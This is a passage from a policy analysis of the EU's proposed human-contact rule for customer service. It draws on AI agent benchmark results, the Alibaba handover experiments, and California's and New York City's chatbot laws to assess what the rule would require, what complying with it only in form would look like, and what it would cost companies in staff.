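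The experiment has limits as evidence about Article 25. The standard cases made up only 5.8% of all chats, the software dates from 2024, and only 17% of chats received a rating. All the customers had already been through an older, scripted chatbot. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues compared people with an AI agent that people supervised. No group of customers was served by the AI agent alone, so the experiment did not test the kind of chatbot in Grossmann's example.

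Tannenbaum's results suggest that software can match people in sales. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, an AI sales agent turned 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with it into customers, compared with 11.20% for human staff. Each conversation with the agent cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation. It also would not transfer easily to complaints, because software that handles claims well leads the company to pay out money rather than earn it.

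*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models handle complaints, using 2,500 scenarios built from real complaints on the social network X. The simulated customers revealed the facts only gradually, as real customers do. The models often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong, and did much better when they had all the facts from the start. Customers who accept an early offer may get less than they are owed, as when a passenger entitled to €250 takes a €50 voucher.

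The choice of model made a large difference. In airline complaints, 46% of the simulated customers broke off the conversation with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Ng and colleagues also found that giving GPT-5 guidance on procedure raised its average score for handling complaints from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5. GPT-5 was the study's main judge, so it was scoring its own responses, and simulated customers may be more patient or more easily satisfied than real ones. Still, the results suggest that a company's chatbot can be much worse than the technology allows because the company chose a cheap model or gave it poor instructions.

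### What the tests of AI agents measure

Most published scores come from tau-bench, a family of tests from Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents. An AI agent chats with a simulated customer who wants, for instance, to change a flight. The agent has to follow the airline's written policy and use its booking tools. A program then checks whether the database contains the right booking. This is a much better measure than deflection, because a polite conversation that leaves the booking wrong counts as a failure.

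The best agents now succeed at the older tasks most of the time. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tests into Japanese and corrected them. On this version, Claude Fable 5 solved 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecoms tasks.

Their corrections give reason to doubt earlier scores. About 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some of these, the customer had several payment cards and never specified which to use, so the agent had to guess. The original scoring also left out conversations in which the agent repeatedly produced an empty reply. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under that rule, but only 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted the empty replies as failures. The old rule inflated the scores of weak software by leaving out failures, much as a deflection rate does.

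Chatbot performance also varies by language, mainly for weaker models. On airline tasks that needed no repair, the small Qwen3.5-9B solved 82.9% in English and 52.8% in Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on these tasks in Japanese than in English, but slightly better in Japanese on retail and telecoms tasks. Results in Japanese are a poor guide to performance in Finnish or Greek, but a company that uses a small model to save money may serve some of its European customers much worse than others.

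Chatbots score lower on harder tests. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* simulates a bank with 698 internal documents on its products and procedures. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 uses of the bank's tools. A customer might dispute a transaction and ask for a higher credit limit in the same chat, and the chatbot has to discover that the bank's policies on the two requests interact.

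| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks in Japanese (Yano and colleagues) | 90.7% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Retail tasks in Japanese (Yano and colleagues) | 85.1% | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Banking tasks at launch, March 2026 (Sierra) | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Banking tasks, later in 2026 (Sierra) | 37.4% | GPT-5.5 |

By December 2026, the best score on the banking tasks was 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max, according to the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, although the two testers may use different settings. The true best score could be higher, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking test in its main index and may not have run the newest models on it.

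Sierra also measures how often an agent solves the same task four times in a row, and GPT-5.5 did so for 20.6% of the banking tasks. If its single-attempt success rate of 37.4% applied equally to every task, it would pass all four attempts only about 2% of the time (0.374⁴). The actual rate is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, while its success on the rest is partly luck. Customers with the same problem from that last group could get different answers. A company could limit the harm by testing which requests its agent handles reliably and sending the others to staff.

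A separate test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), had similar results. It ran sixteen AI systems on 555 business tasks, 125 of them in customer support. Support was by far the hardest area, with an average score of 56% and a best score of 68%, and every system did worse in it than overall. The system that did best in support came only twelfth overall, so a company that buys the top model in a general ranking may not get the best customer service.

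Customers who can't use a chat window, including some older people, may get a less capable version of a company's software when they phone. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* tested AI agents on simulated calls in English, using 278 of the tasks from the text version of the test. The best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents reached about 85%. Every provider's agent did worse with background noise, varied accents and interruptions than with clean audio.

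These tests compare models with one another, not with employees, who also misread policies and press the wrong button. A score of 51% means that the software often fails at a banking task, but a new, low-paid temporary worker might do no better.

### When a person is the fallback

The Alibaba experiment gives some idea of how handovers work in practice. Wang and colleagues examined 11,069 chats that the AI agent started and compared each with a similar chat that an employee had handled from start to finish.

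| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Monitoring software found a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker decided to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points lower | 0.52 lower |
| Monitoring software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

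A person took over in 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had selected standard cases that it expected the AI agent to solve. Without this handover, many of those customers would presumably have been stuck with the agent. When the software had reached its limits and a worker stepped in early, customers rated the service about as highly as if they had spoken to a person throughout, although it took longer.

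Human takeover worked badly when the customer was already frustrated. Workers who took over at that point replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. These customers may also have had harder problems, since matching similar chats can't account for every difference. The drop in repeat contacts when workers stepped in on their own initiative is also uncertain, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

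These results matter for the dispute over what should trigger Article 25. If the right begins only after the chatbot has failed, many customers could reach staff when they are already angry and the employee is unlikely to be able to help. A right to ask for a person at any time would let them leave the chatbot earlier. But at Alibaba, the company's software or its workers decided when to hand customers over, so the experiment doesn't show when customers would have asked for a person.

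How a company transfers customers from a chatbot to an employee also matters. In a "cold" transfer, the customer has to explain everything again, while in a "warm" one the employee already knows what has happened. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models how people choose between chatbots and live agents and, based on a customer survey, assumes that they dislike cold transfers more. Having to repeat details, such as typing a booking number for the third time, gives an airline passenger another reason to drop a claim.

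### AI that assists staff

AI can also help employees without talking to the customer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an AI assistant that suggested replies for customer support staff to send. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average, and by up to 30% among less experienced staff.

Every customer in the study still dealt with a person, although people sometimes cite the result as evidence that AI can do the work of support staff. It is better evidence that meeting a duty to provide human support could become cheaper. If a conversation costs €6 in staff time and an employee can handle 15% more conversations per hour, the cost falls to about €5.22.

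*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba tested another assistant of this kind. The software drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat, and employees could use, change or ignore the draft. Chats became faster and customers' ratings rose, but repeat contacts within three days did not change significantly. Weaker employees improved most, but the best ones got worse, possibly because using the tool disrupted their habit of handling several chats at once.

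At the same company, customer ratings rose when AI drafted text for staff and fell when AI spoke to customers directly. The two experiments covered different chats, and neither found a clear effect on how often, on average, customers contacted the company again. The comparison still suggests that customers care who is talking to them, even when the outcome is much the same.

### Air Canada and Klarna

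In one well-known chatbot failure, reaching a person did not resolve the customer's problem. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline didn't allow such claims after travel. Moffatt later reached an employee, who admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading, but the airline still refused to pay.

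Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts and has no legal force in the EU. But it illustrates why a human contact who has no power to correct a mistake may be worth little, and why customers also need companies to be liable for what their software tells them.

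Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company changing its mind, though it changed less than many headlines suggested. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats, according to Customer Experience Dive. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* quotes him saying that customers should know "there will be always a human if you want".

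Klarna kept the chatbot, which still handled two thirds of inquiries after the change of course. It intended the new recruits to replace outsourced workers, not the software, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". Klarna also said that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the chatbot's launch, but the company's figure has no comparison group, and the drop could include customers who gave up. Klarna had in effect adopted the arrangement that Article 25 would require, with software for most requests and a person for customers who ask.

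### Who still needs a person

On the available measures, good software handles a simple change to an order about as well as an employee does, and much faster. A customer with a standard request outside office hours is probably better off using a chatbot than waiting for an employee.

The case for a person is strongest when the chatbot can't verify the customer's identity or isn't authorized to act. DECTA, a payments company, examined negative app reviews that blamed a chatbot for an unresolved problem with a bank or payment app. Identity checks, declined payments, login trouble and suspended accounts made up 57% of the reviews it could classify. DECTA has a commercial interest in the subject, and angry reviewers are not typical customers. But the pattern makes sense, because customers who can't log in often can't use the chatbot inside the app. Companies also have good reason not to let software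 unlock accounts for anyone with a convincing story.

Complaints that depend on several interacting rules also still need people, as the banking scores show. Many customers who rely on the telephone need a person too, as do those who have already lost patience and anyone whose claim the software has wrongly refused. Age or disability alone is a poor guide to who needs an employee, since even a confident 30-year-old with a frozen bank account needs one.

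Better models weaken part of this case. Voice agents more than doubled their score in eight months, and software will probably handle some tasks routinely that it fails at today before the DFA could apply in 2028 or 2029. If human agents no longer solve more problems than software, supporters of the right will have to rely more on accountability and on customers' wish to speak to a human.

But better models would also make the rule cheaper to follow. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company, a conversation with staff costs €6, and everyone whose problem the chatbot doesn't solve talks to an employee. If the chatbot solves 60% of the problems, staff cost €2,400. If it solves 95%, they cost €300. The saving depends on customers trying the chatbot first. If the 62% of shoppers who want to be able to reach a person quickly all insisted on one from the start, the company would pay at least €3,720,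 even with a perfect chatbot.

A better model also does not remove an airline's incentive to let valid claims lapse. Software that is good at explaining why a passenger is owed money could be just as good at persuading her to drop a valid claim.

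## What similar laws require and what they have achieved

California and New York City have drawn up rules similar to the EU's human-contact rule, but it is too early to tell whether they get customers to staff sooner or what they cost. California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York City's was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. Their texts are still useful to the DFA's negotiators because they cover points that Article 25 seems to leave open, such as how long a customer may have to wait.

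### California's 15-minute rule

California's statute only requires companies to make a "good faith effort" to let customers speak to a human agent within 15 minutes of asking, or at a time scheduled within one business day, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes a stronger rule, under which customers have a right to speak to an agent within those time limits.

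The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for an employee on every customer service channel. Customers don't have to try the chatbot first or show that it has failed, so the law is closer to the right Grossmann described than to the fallback in Markus's summary. The duty applies whether or not the company uses AI, so it covers old telephone menus as well as language models.

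Suppose a new washing machine floods a kitchen in Sacramento at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and the owner types "agent" into the retailer's chat. The retailer can connect her to an employee by 4:15. If its support team doesn't work weekends, it can probably schedule a call from an employee on Monday instead. Once she reaches someone, the retailer has to try to keep each hold below 15 minutes and her total wait below an hour. If the flood happens at midnight, the retailer can leave her with the chatbot until morning.

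Rick Chavez Zbur, the Democrat who wrote the bill, named health care and utilities among the services where being unable to reach a person can have serious consequences. But the final law exempts hospitals for nearly all their dealings with patients, including billing. It also exempts credit bureaus, as well as telecoms and water services that comply with the state regulator's own rules. The law also seems to exclude services with a free version and paid upgrades, although the wording leaves some doubt about customers who already pay.

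Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. They can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Customers cannot sue under it, so someone who waits three hours for an employee can only report the company, and prosecutors decide whether to act.

### How the bill changed

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the California bill in January 2026. A press release from his office, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), said it would guarantee Californians the right to speak with a human. An early version would have given companies five minutes to connect a customer to a human. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the limits too rigid.

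Lawmakers then raised the limit to 15 minutes, added the option of an appointment and replaced the flat duty with a duty to make a good faith effort. They also removed two provisions that would have helped enforcement. One required companies to have a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone, and the other let the state's attorney general write detailed regulations. However, they also made the law stricter by penalising single violations, where the early version had penalised only a "pattern or practice" of them.

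Business groups were still dissatisfied. In a coalition letter led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026), they called the longer time limits an improvement but considered any time limit unsuited to customer service. They also objected that nobody knew how the attorney general would measure or audit a company's good faith. The final law sets a loose test of good faith, which a company passes if it follows "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" meant to keep it within the law. A prosecutor would therefore have to examine how the company planned its staffing as well as how long customers waited. A retailer that planned sensibly but still left people waiting for 40 minutes on a busy Monday may not have broken the law.

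The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, lists 10 supporters and 22 opponents. Nine supporters are labour organisations, led by the Communications Workers of America, which sponsored the bill. In Brussels, consumer organisations have been the main advocates of a right to reach a human. The California law could therefore succeed for most of its supporters by preserving call-centre jobs, even if it didn't get more customers their refunds.

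InternetWorks, an industry group that opposed the bill, argued that it would discourage useful AI. If offering a chatbot to a few users obliged a company to provide staff for all users, the company might offer only help pages and user forums instead. This worry was reasonable for free services, many of which the final law does not cover. It is less convincing for large companies that sell things, because they must provide a route to a person on whatever channels they use for customer service, whether or not they have a chatbot.

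### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, the city's administration called them the first of their kind in the country, although California had enacted its law three weeks earlier. New York's rules would reach many more companies than California's, as they would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. They would cover any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating.

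New York City's proposed rules would require companies to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that this includes phone menus as well as AI chatbots. A company that promises customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sends people to irrelevant menus or gives them wrong answers would also be committing a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice. California's law has no comparable standard, so a chatbot that works badly is legal there as long as it lets customers reach a person.

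Gold (2026) reported in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* that businesses would have to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot couldn't help them. The draft is more flexible, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. The city would presume that a company offering no way to reach a person is breaking the rules, but the company could try to prove otherwise. A retailer might do so by showing that its AI agent solves customers' problems. This would partly meet CCIA Europe's demand that the law regulate results, though the company would have to produce the evidence.

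Most companies would probably prefer to avoid the presumption by offering a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form, the hours when staff are on duty, and a callback with a stated timeframe.

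Some of these alternatives are much more useful than others. A callback could solve the problem, whereas with a list of opening hours the customer just has to try again. But not everyone needs a live conversation. Brinsa cites an anonymous comment on the proposal from someone who had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system to leave a message about a prescription. A voicemail inbox would have been enough for this customer, who wasn't asking for an employee.

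The city justifies the rules partly with a 2023 Gartner survey, which Brinsa also cites. Customers who had used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17%. Both figures predate most of today's AI agents, but the gap between them will probably last longer than the figures themselves, because in a billing dispute the company has to agree that it charged too much.

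WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) helps explain why the city wants a specific rule. The department must currently complete a lengthy rulemaking process before it can challenge an unconscionable practice. A bill introduced in the city council on 12 November would let it act faster. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement generally, because the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division. The European consumer authorities that Alexandre de Streel described as short of money and staff would find it harder to police a standard as open as "unreasonable".

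The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Two days before the hearing, WilmerHale still described the rules as proposed. Samuel Levine, the department's head, told reporters that the start date would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then get a transition period.

### The two texts compared

| | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
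| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
| What triggers the duty | A request during business hours | Use of an automated system for customer service |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No fixed limit, but an estimated wait |
| Channel | Those the company already uses | A queue for a person, or one of seven alternatives |
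| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors | The city's consumer department |
| Sanction | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 per violation, plus restitution |

California's rule is easier for customers to understand because they can time a 15-minute limit themselves. New York's would do more for customers of small companies, and restitution would return some of the money to the people who lost it.

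Neither approach would work well in the EU without changes. If Article 25 applied to companies of every size with California's time limit, a shop with three employees would struggle to meet the limit whenever two of them were busy. New York's alternatives would suit that shop better, but they would let an airline give a stranded passenger only an email address. The DFA's negotiators could combine the two, with a fixed time limit for large companies and a callback or a written reply by the next working day for small ones.

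Spain adopted a customer service law in December 2025 with limits on waiting times, a rule on automated answering and a transition period for companies. The law is too recent for there to be much evidence of its effects. Spain could lose more than most member states in the negotiations, because Article 25 might override its waiting-time limits if the final text bars stricter national rules.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) recalls that the Biden administration promised one in August 2024. The country's consumer finance regulator planned to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it never published a draft rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, two senators later proposed a wider bill that would let customers ask for a transfer to a US call centre. That bill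 has not passed.

### Laws that require someone with authority

Other American laws focus more on what the human can do than on how to reach one. Elliott describes a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, that lets people request human review after an algorithm makes a consequential decision against them. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision. Also from 2027, health insurers in Georgia won't be able to refuse approval for a treatment until a human has reviewed and approved the refusal.

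California's new privacy rules are less direct. From 2027, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must let consumers opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Elliott objects that companies can use this exception as a loophole. But the exception may still help consumers, because it gives companies that want to keep using their software a reason to set up a proper appeal.

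All these laws apply only to important decisions, such as those on credit, housing, jobs or health care. They would not have helped Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her PayPal account of $125 in the summer of 2026. PayPal's automated assistant said it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer.

Under the American laws, therefore, a customer may still not reach someone with the authority to solve the problem. California's new customer service law would get the owner of the washing machine to an employee, but wouldn't require that employee to be able to approve a repair. Colorado's law requires a reviewer with that kind of power, but a refused repair would probably not count as a consequential decision.

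### Complying in form only

Pollick's experience shows one way a company can offer a person without providing one. A clearly visible button could lead back to the chatbot. The remedy is to require companies to connect customers to a person, not just offer to. California's law mostly does this, because the company must try to connect the customer or make an appointment. New York's single step would have to place the customer in an actual queue.

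A company can also make the route to a person hard to find. California's June draft required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person, but the final law requires only a "simple" one. A chatbot complies if it recognizes common commands such as "agent", even if nothing on the screen tells customers to type that. Customers unused to chatbots may never guess the word. Restoring "clear" and "conspicuous" would close most of this gap, as would requiring the chatbot to mention the option at the start of the conversation and again after any answer the customer rejects.

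Long queues are the most obvious way for a company to deter people from reaching a human while complying with the law. The Californian committee's analysis quotes a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of those people would wait 11 minutes or more. A company could therefore comply by keeping everyone waiting for 14 minutes, and most people would probably give up. A shorter limit would prevent this but cost more in staff, especially at busy times. Adding New York's estimated wait would be cheap and would at least let people decide whether to stay.

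The effect of a waiting limit also depends on how the law measures waiting. Suppose 900 customers wait two minutes each and 100 wait two hours. The average is 13.8 minutes, which would satisfy a 15-minute limit on the average wait. California avoids this problem by applying its limit to each request, although a company could still use good planning as a defence. The company in this example would break a rule that at least 95% of customers must reach a person within 15 minutes, since only 90% did. Such a rule would also allow for an occasional bad day without a dispute over good faith.

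Customers passed from one department to another can also wait a long time in total, even if each wait is short. California limits the total wait to one hour, including time spent in queues for a more senior employee. The law doesn't specify whether the hour starts again if the customer hangs up and calls back.

A company might avoid live contact by steering customers to slower channels. California's 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company with no telephone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one, provided customers can promptly reach an employee in some other way. This gives companies a reason to close their lines before that date, and the law doesn't clearly stop them from doing so afterwards. Lawmakers could require companies to keep a channel they already use for sales open for customer service, so a retailer that takes orders by phone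 would also have to take complaints by phone. They would also need to set a separate deadline for written requests.

Appointments create a similar risk. If an employee calls while the customer is driving and never tries again, the company has arguably made its good faith effort. A better rule would let the customer choose from several times, require a second attempt and make it a violation if the company never calls.

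It is harder for a law to deal with staff who have no power to decide. California defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support, which includes a contractor reading from a script. Colorado's wording would close that gap, but giving every employee the authority to overturn any decision would be expensive and would invite fraud. A more practical rule would let a junior employee answer first, as long as they can transfer the customer to someone with authority within the same time limit.

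Time limits can make service worse. InternetWorks warned that the Californian limits would push staff to finish quickly instead of solving the problem. A company that measures only how fast its employees pick up the phone will tend to get short, useless conversations. New York's draft would partly guard against this by requiring companies to count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions ended in a solution without a transfer to a person, and how many were with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours.

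The second count should expose software that sends people away with their problem unsolved, much as repeat contacts did in the Alibaba experiments. But Brinsa points out that it misses customers who give up for good. According to the summary of the essay on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the required logs would also show only whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, not whether anyone then corrected the charge. Authorities could check that for a sample of complaints each year.

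New York's draft would also bar companies from defending themselves against any of the department's rules by arguing that they had relied on technology. Air Canada made a similar argument in British Columbia and lost, and a general rule would spare other customers from having to fight the same case.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

How well these rules deter companies depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a large company ignores 100,000 requests for a person in a year, saving $600,000 because answering each would have cost $6. In California, if a court treats the whole policy as a single violation, the maximum penalty is $5,000, far less than the company saved. If each customer counts as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum is almost $1 billion. In New York, the fines would be $525 for a single violation and about $350 million if each customer counts separately,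 before restitution.

California's statute doesn't specify which reading applies. A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to the higher figure, but the threat of it could make a company settle. The DFA's fines avoid this uncertainty because they depend on turnover, though authorities would still have to decide how serious a breach was.

### What is known about costs and results

Neither American text has produced data on waiting times, complaints or prices. InternetWorks predicts higher prices or fewer services but gives no figure. The lawyer Alexei Klestoff expects companies to keep automating customer service but save less money by doing so, because they will have to plan for more staff (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). That seems plausible for companies that now make human agents hard to reach. Companies that already answer within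 15 minutes should see little change beyond the cost of checking that they comply.

California's law could produce useful evidence before the EU has to decide. If the DFA took as long to pass as the UCPD did, it would pass around October 2028, when California's law would have been in force for 21 months. But that law doesn't require companies to report their waiting times, so the only evidence may be prosecutions and news stories unless somebody collects better data.

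Researchers could measure the effect of California's law fairly cheaply by contacting companies as ordinary customers, asking for a person and recording how long it takes and whether that person can fix anything. The law's revenue threshold would give them a comparison group, since a retailer with $550 million in revenue has to comply while a similar one with $450 million doesn't. If waits fell at the larger companies but not at the smaller ones, the law would be the likely reason. Researchers could compare prices the same way, but an increase of a few cents per order would be hard to detect.

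## What companies that use AI in customer support would have to change

Under Article 25, companies that use a chatbot to keep customers away from staff would have to redesign it and probably hire people, while those that already let customers reach staff would have little to change. The redesign should be fairly cheap, so whether companies can afford the changes depends mostly on staffing costs. Because there is no data yet from California or New York, companies have to estimate those costs from their own figures.

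### The support system, step by step

Markus's summary contains one firm requirement: companies must give customers a way to reach a real person when chatbots or FAQ pages don't help. The table separates this from what courts would probably read into Article 25 or Article 10, and from what is merely prudent. The "probably required" column is inferred from summaries of the two articles and from existing consumer law, and the final text could prove it wrong.

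| Part of the system | Required | Probably required | Prudent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Nothing stated | A route to staff that customers can find | A visible button from the start |
| Request for a person | A route to staff once the software hasn't helped | Recognition of ordinary wording | Acting on the first request |
| Handover | A real person at the end of it | No loop back to the chatbot | Passing on the conversation |
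| Queue | Nothing stated | A wait short enough for the route to be usable | An estimated wait and a callback |
| Staff authority | Nothing stated | Unclear | Power to correct the software |
| Hours and languages | Nothing stated | Regular hours and the language of the sale | A way to leave a request at night |
| Records | Nothing stated | Evidence that the route works | Times, transcripts and old versions of the chatbot |

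The AI Act already requires the greeting to disclose that the customer is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The greeting could also explain how to reach an employee. Ströbele Romero reports that Henna Virkkunen wants the option to switch off addictive features to be "very visible". Virkkunen was discussing a different provision, but the same standard would suit a support button. A very visible button would also help the company avoid a second redesign if Parliament turned the fallback into a right to reach a human on demand.

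Customers ask for a person in many ways, such as "agent", "can somebody call me?" or "this is useless". A scripted chatbot may recognise only the first. A language model usually recognises all three, but the company may have instructed it to try two more answers before it transfers anyone. The company can check its current software by taking 200 old chats in which customers asked for a person and counting how many of those requests the software would act on.

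Some customers never ask for a person. If the duty begins when the software hasn't helped, they may be entitled to one anyway, for example after typing the same question three times. The chatbot should therefore offer a transfer when a customer repeats a question or needs something it isn't authorised to do. It should probably do this early, because handovers in Alibaba's experiment went badly once customers were frustrated.

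### When "please rephrase" becomes a breach

Many chatbots ask customers to rephrase a question before they offer a person. Asking once is reasonable if the message was unclear. But if a phone company's customer types "I want to speak to someone about my bill" and the chatbot replies three times that it didn't understand, the company has broken Article 25 under a right on demand, because it ignored her request. Under a fallback, the company could argue after the first reply that the software might still help her, but it could hardly argue that after the third.

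The design could also breach Article 10, which bans deceptive interfaces. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban covers operating such an interface as well as designing one, and includes interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour. A company that bought its chatbot from a supplier would still be operating it. If the software recognised the customer's request and the company programmed it to reply as if it hadn't, the reply is deceptive. If the software failed to recognise the request, the "materially distort" wording could still apply, because customers who give up may pay bills they don't owe.

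The blog notes that the wording resembles Article 25(1) of the DSA, so decisions on that article offer some guidance. The DSA says the Commission may issue guidelines on certain practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. The German law firm Heuking (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act – Implementation Obligations Companies Need to Prepare For*, describes a February 2025 judgment on the sale of ticket insurance. The Higher Regional Court of Bamberg found that manipulative framing, nagging and a misleadingly labelled rejection button together broke the law. Highlighting the insurance offer in colour was not enough on its own to break it.

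By analogy, a company could probably make "continue with the chatbot" the larger button. Also making customers confirm twice that they want a person, and labelling the button that reaches one "end chat", would be a real risk. The safest design asks at most one question and shows the option to reach a person beside it. A question such as "Is this about a bill or a delivery?" is easy to defend if customers can skip it and the answer directs them to the right employee.

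Article 10 concerns online interfaces, so it probably wouldn't cover a telephone menu that uses the same trick. Article 25 and the general ban on unfair practices would have to cover that.

### From the handover to the records

The employee who takes over should see the full transcript, the order, and whatever the chatbot has promised or refused. A summary written by the software saves time, but it can leave out an important detail, so the employee still needs the transcript. The employee should also not assume that the chatbot's refusal settles whether the customer's claim is valid.

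The software vendor Unless describes a system in which an employee handles requests the AI agent can't resolve. The agent drafts a reply and passes it on with the context, and the employee approves or edits the draft before sending it. This would probably satisfy a rule that doesn't specify a channel for human contact, provided the employee really reads each request rather than approving 100 drafts an hour with little review.

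Unless also suggests that companies test their own sites as a customer would. They should count the clicks from a typical help page to a person, check whether the page describes the route in words customers use, and see whether they have to repeat themselves. They should also time the reply, starting when the customer asks for a person rather than when the software puts them in the queue. Unless argues that companies should run this test now because the CRD already requires quick and efficient contact.

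Requests made outside opening hours are harder to handle. Markus opens with someone who gets stuck in a chatbot loop while trying to cancel a streaming subscription at 22:40, the night before it renews. Article 25 is unlikely to require an employee to be available at that hour. The proposed cancellation button would help more. For other requests, the company could record when a message was sent and treat it as received then, so that customers don't miss a deadline because the office is closed.

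A company may also sell in more languages than its staff speak, and an employee who speaks only Spanish can do little for a Finnish customer with a broken washing machine. A court might expect the employee to use the language of the sale, much as the rules on financial services sold at a distance already require. Machine translation could probably handle emails and chats, but telephone calls would need staff who speak the language or very good live translation.

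For each request, the records should show when the customer asked for a person or the software failed, when a person replied, and what that person decided. The company should also keep old versions of the chatbot's instructions and screens, because a complaint may arrive a year later, when nobody remembers what the customer saw. Since the transcripts contain personal data, the company can't keep them indefinitely. Heuking recommends starting with an inventory of all the interfaces customers use, and companies can do this and improve the button for reaching a person before the Act's text is final. Markus warns that changes to support processes take time.

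### What the extra conversations would cost

The following example uses invented but plausible figures:

- A company has 100,000 customer contacts a month.
- Staff now handle 30% of them, and the rule would raise this to 45%.
- Each conversation takes eight minutes.
- An employee has 120 productive hours a month, after holidays, training and breaks.

The rule would add 15,000 conversations, or 2,000 hours of work. The company would need about 17 people on top of the 34 it needs for its current 30,000 conversations. The next table shows how many additional employees it would need, rounded up, for different shares of contacts that reach staff and different lengths of each extra conversation.

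| Share reaching staff under the rule | 5 minutes each | 8 minutes each | 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 45% | 11 | 17 | 25 |
| 60% | 21 | 34 | 50 |

The range from 4 to 50 people is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many more customers would use the right. That number, and the time each case takes, would depend on what triggers the right. A right on demand would bring in more customers, many with simple questions that take five minutes. A fallback would bring in fewer, but their cases would take longer because they would be the ones the software couldn't solve. Bitkom (2026) called for clear EU rules in its reaction to the proposal. Staffing is a good reason to want them, since a company can't plan its team until it knows whether a customer whose claim the chatbot has rejected may ask for a person.

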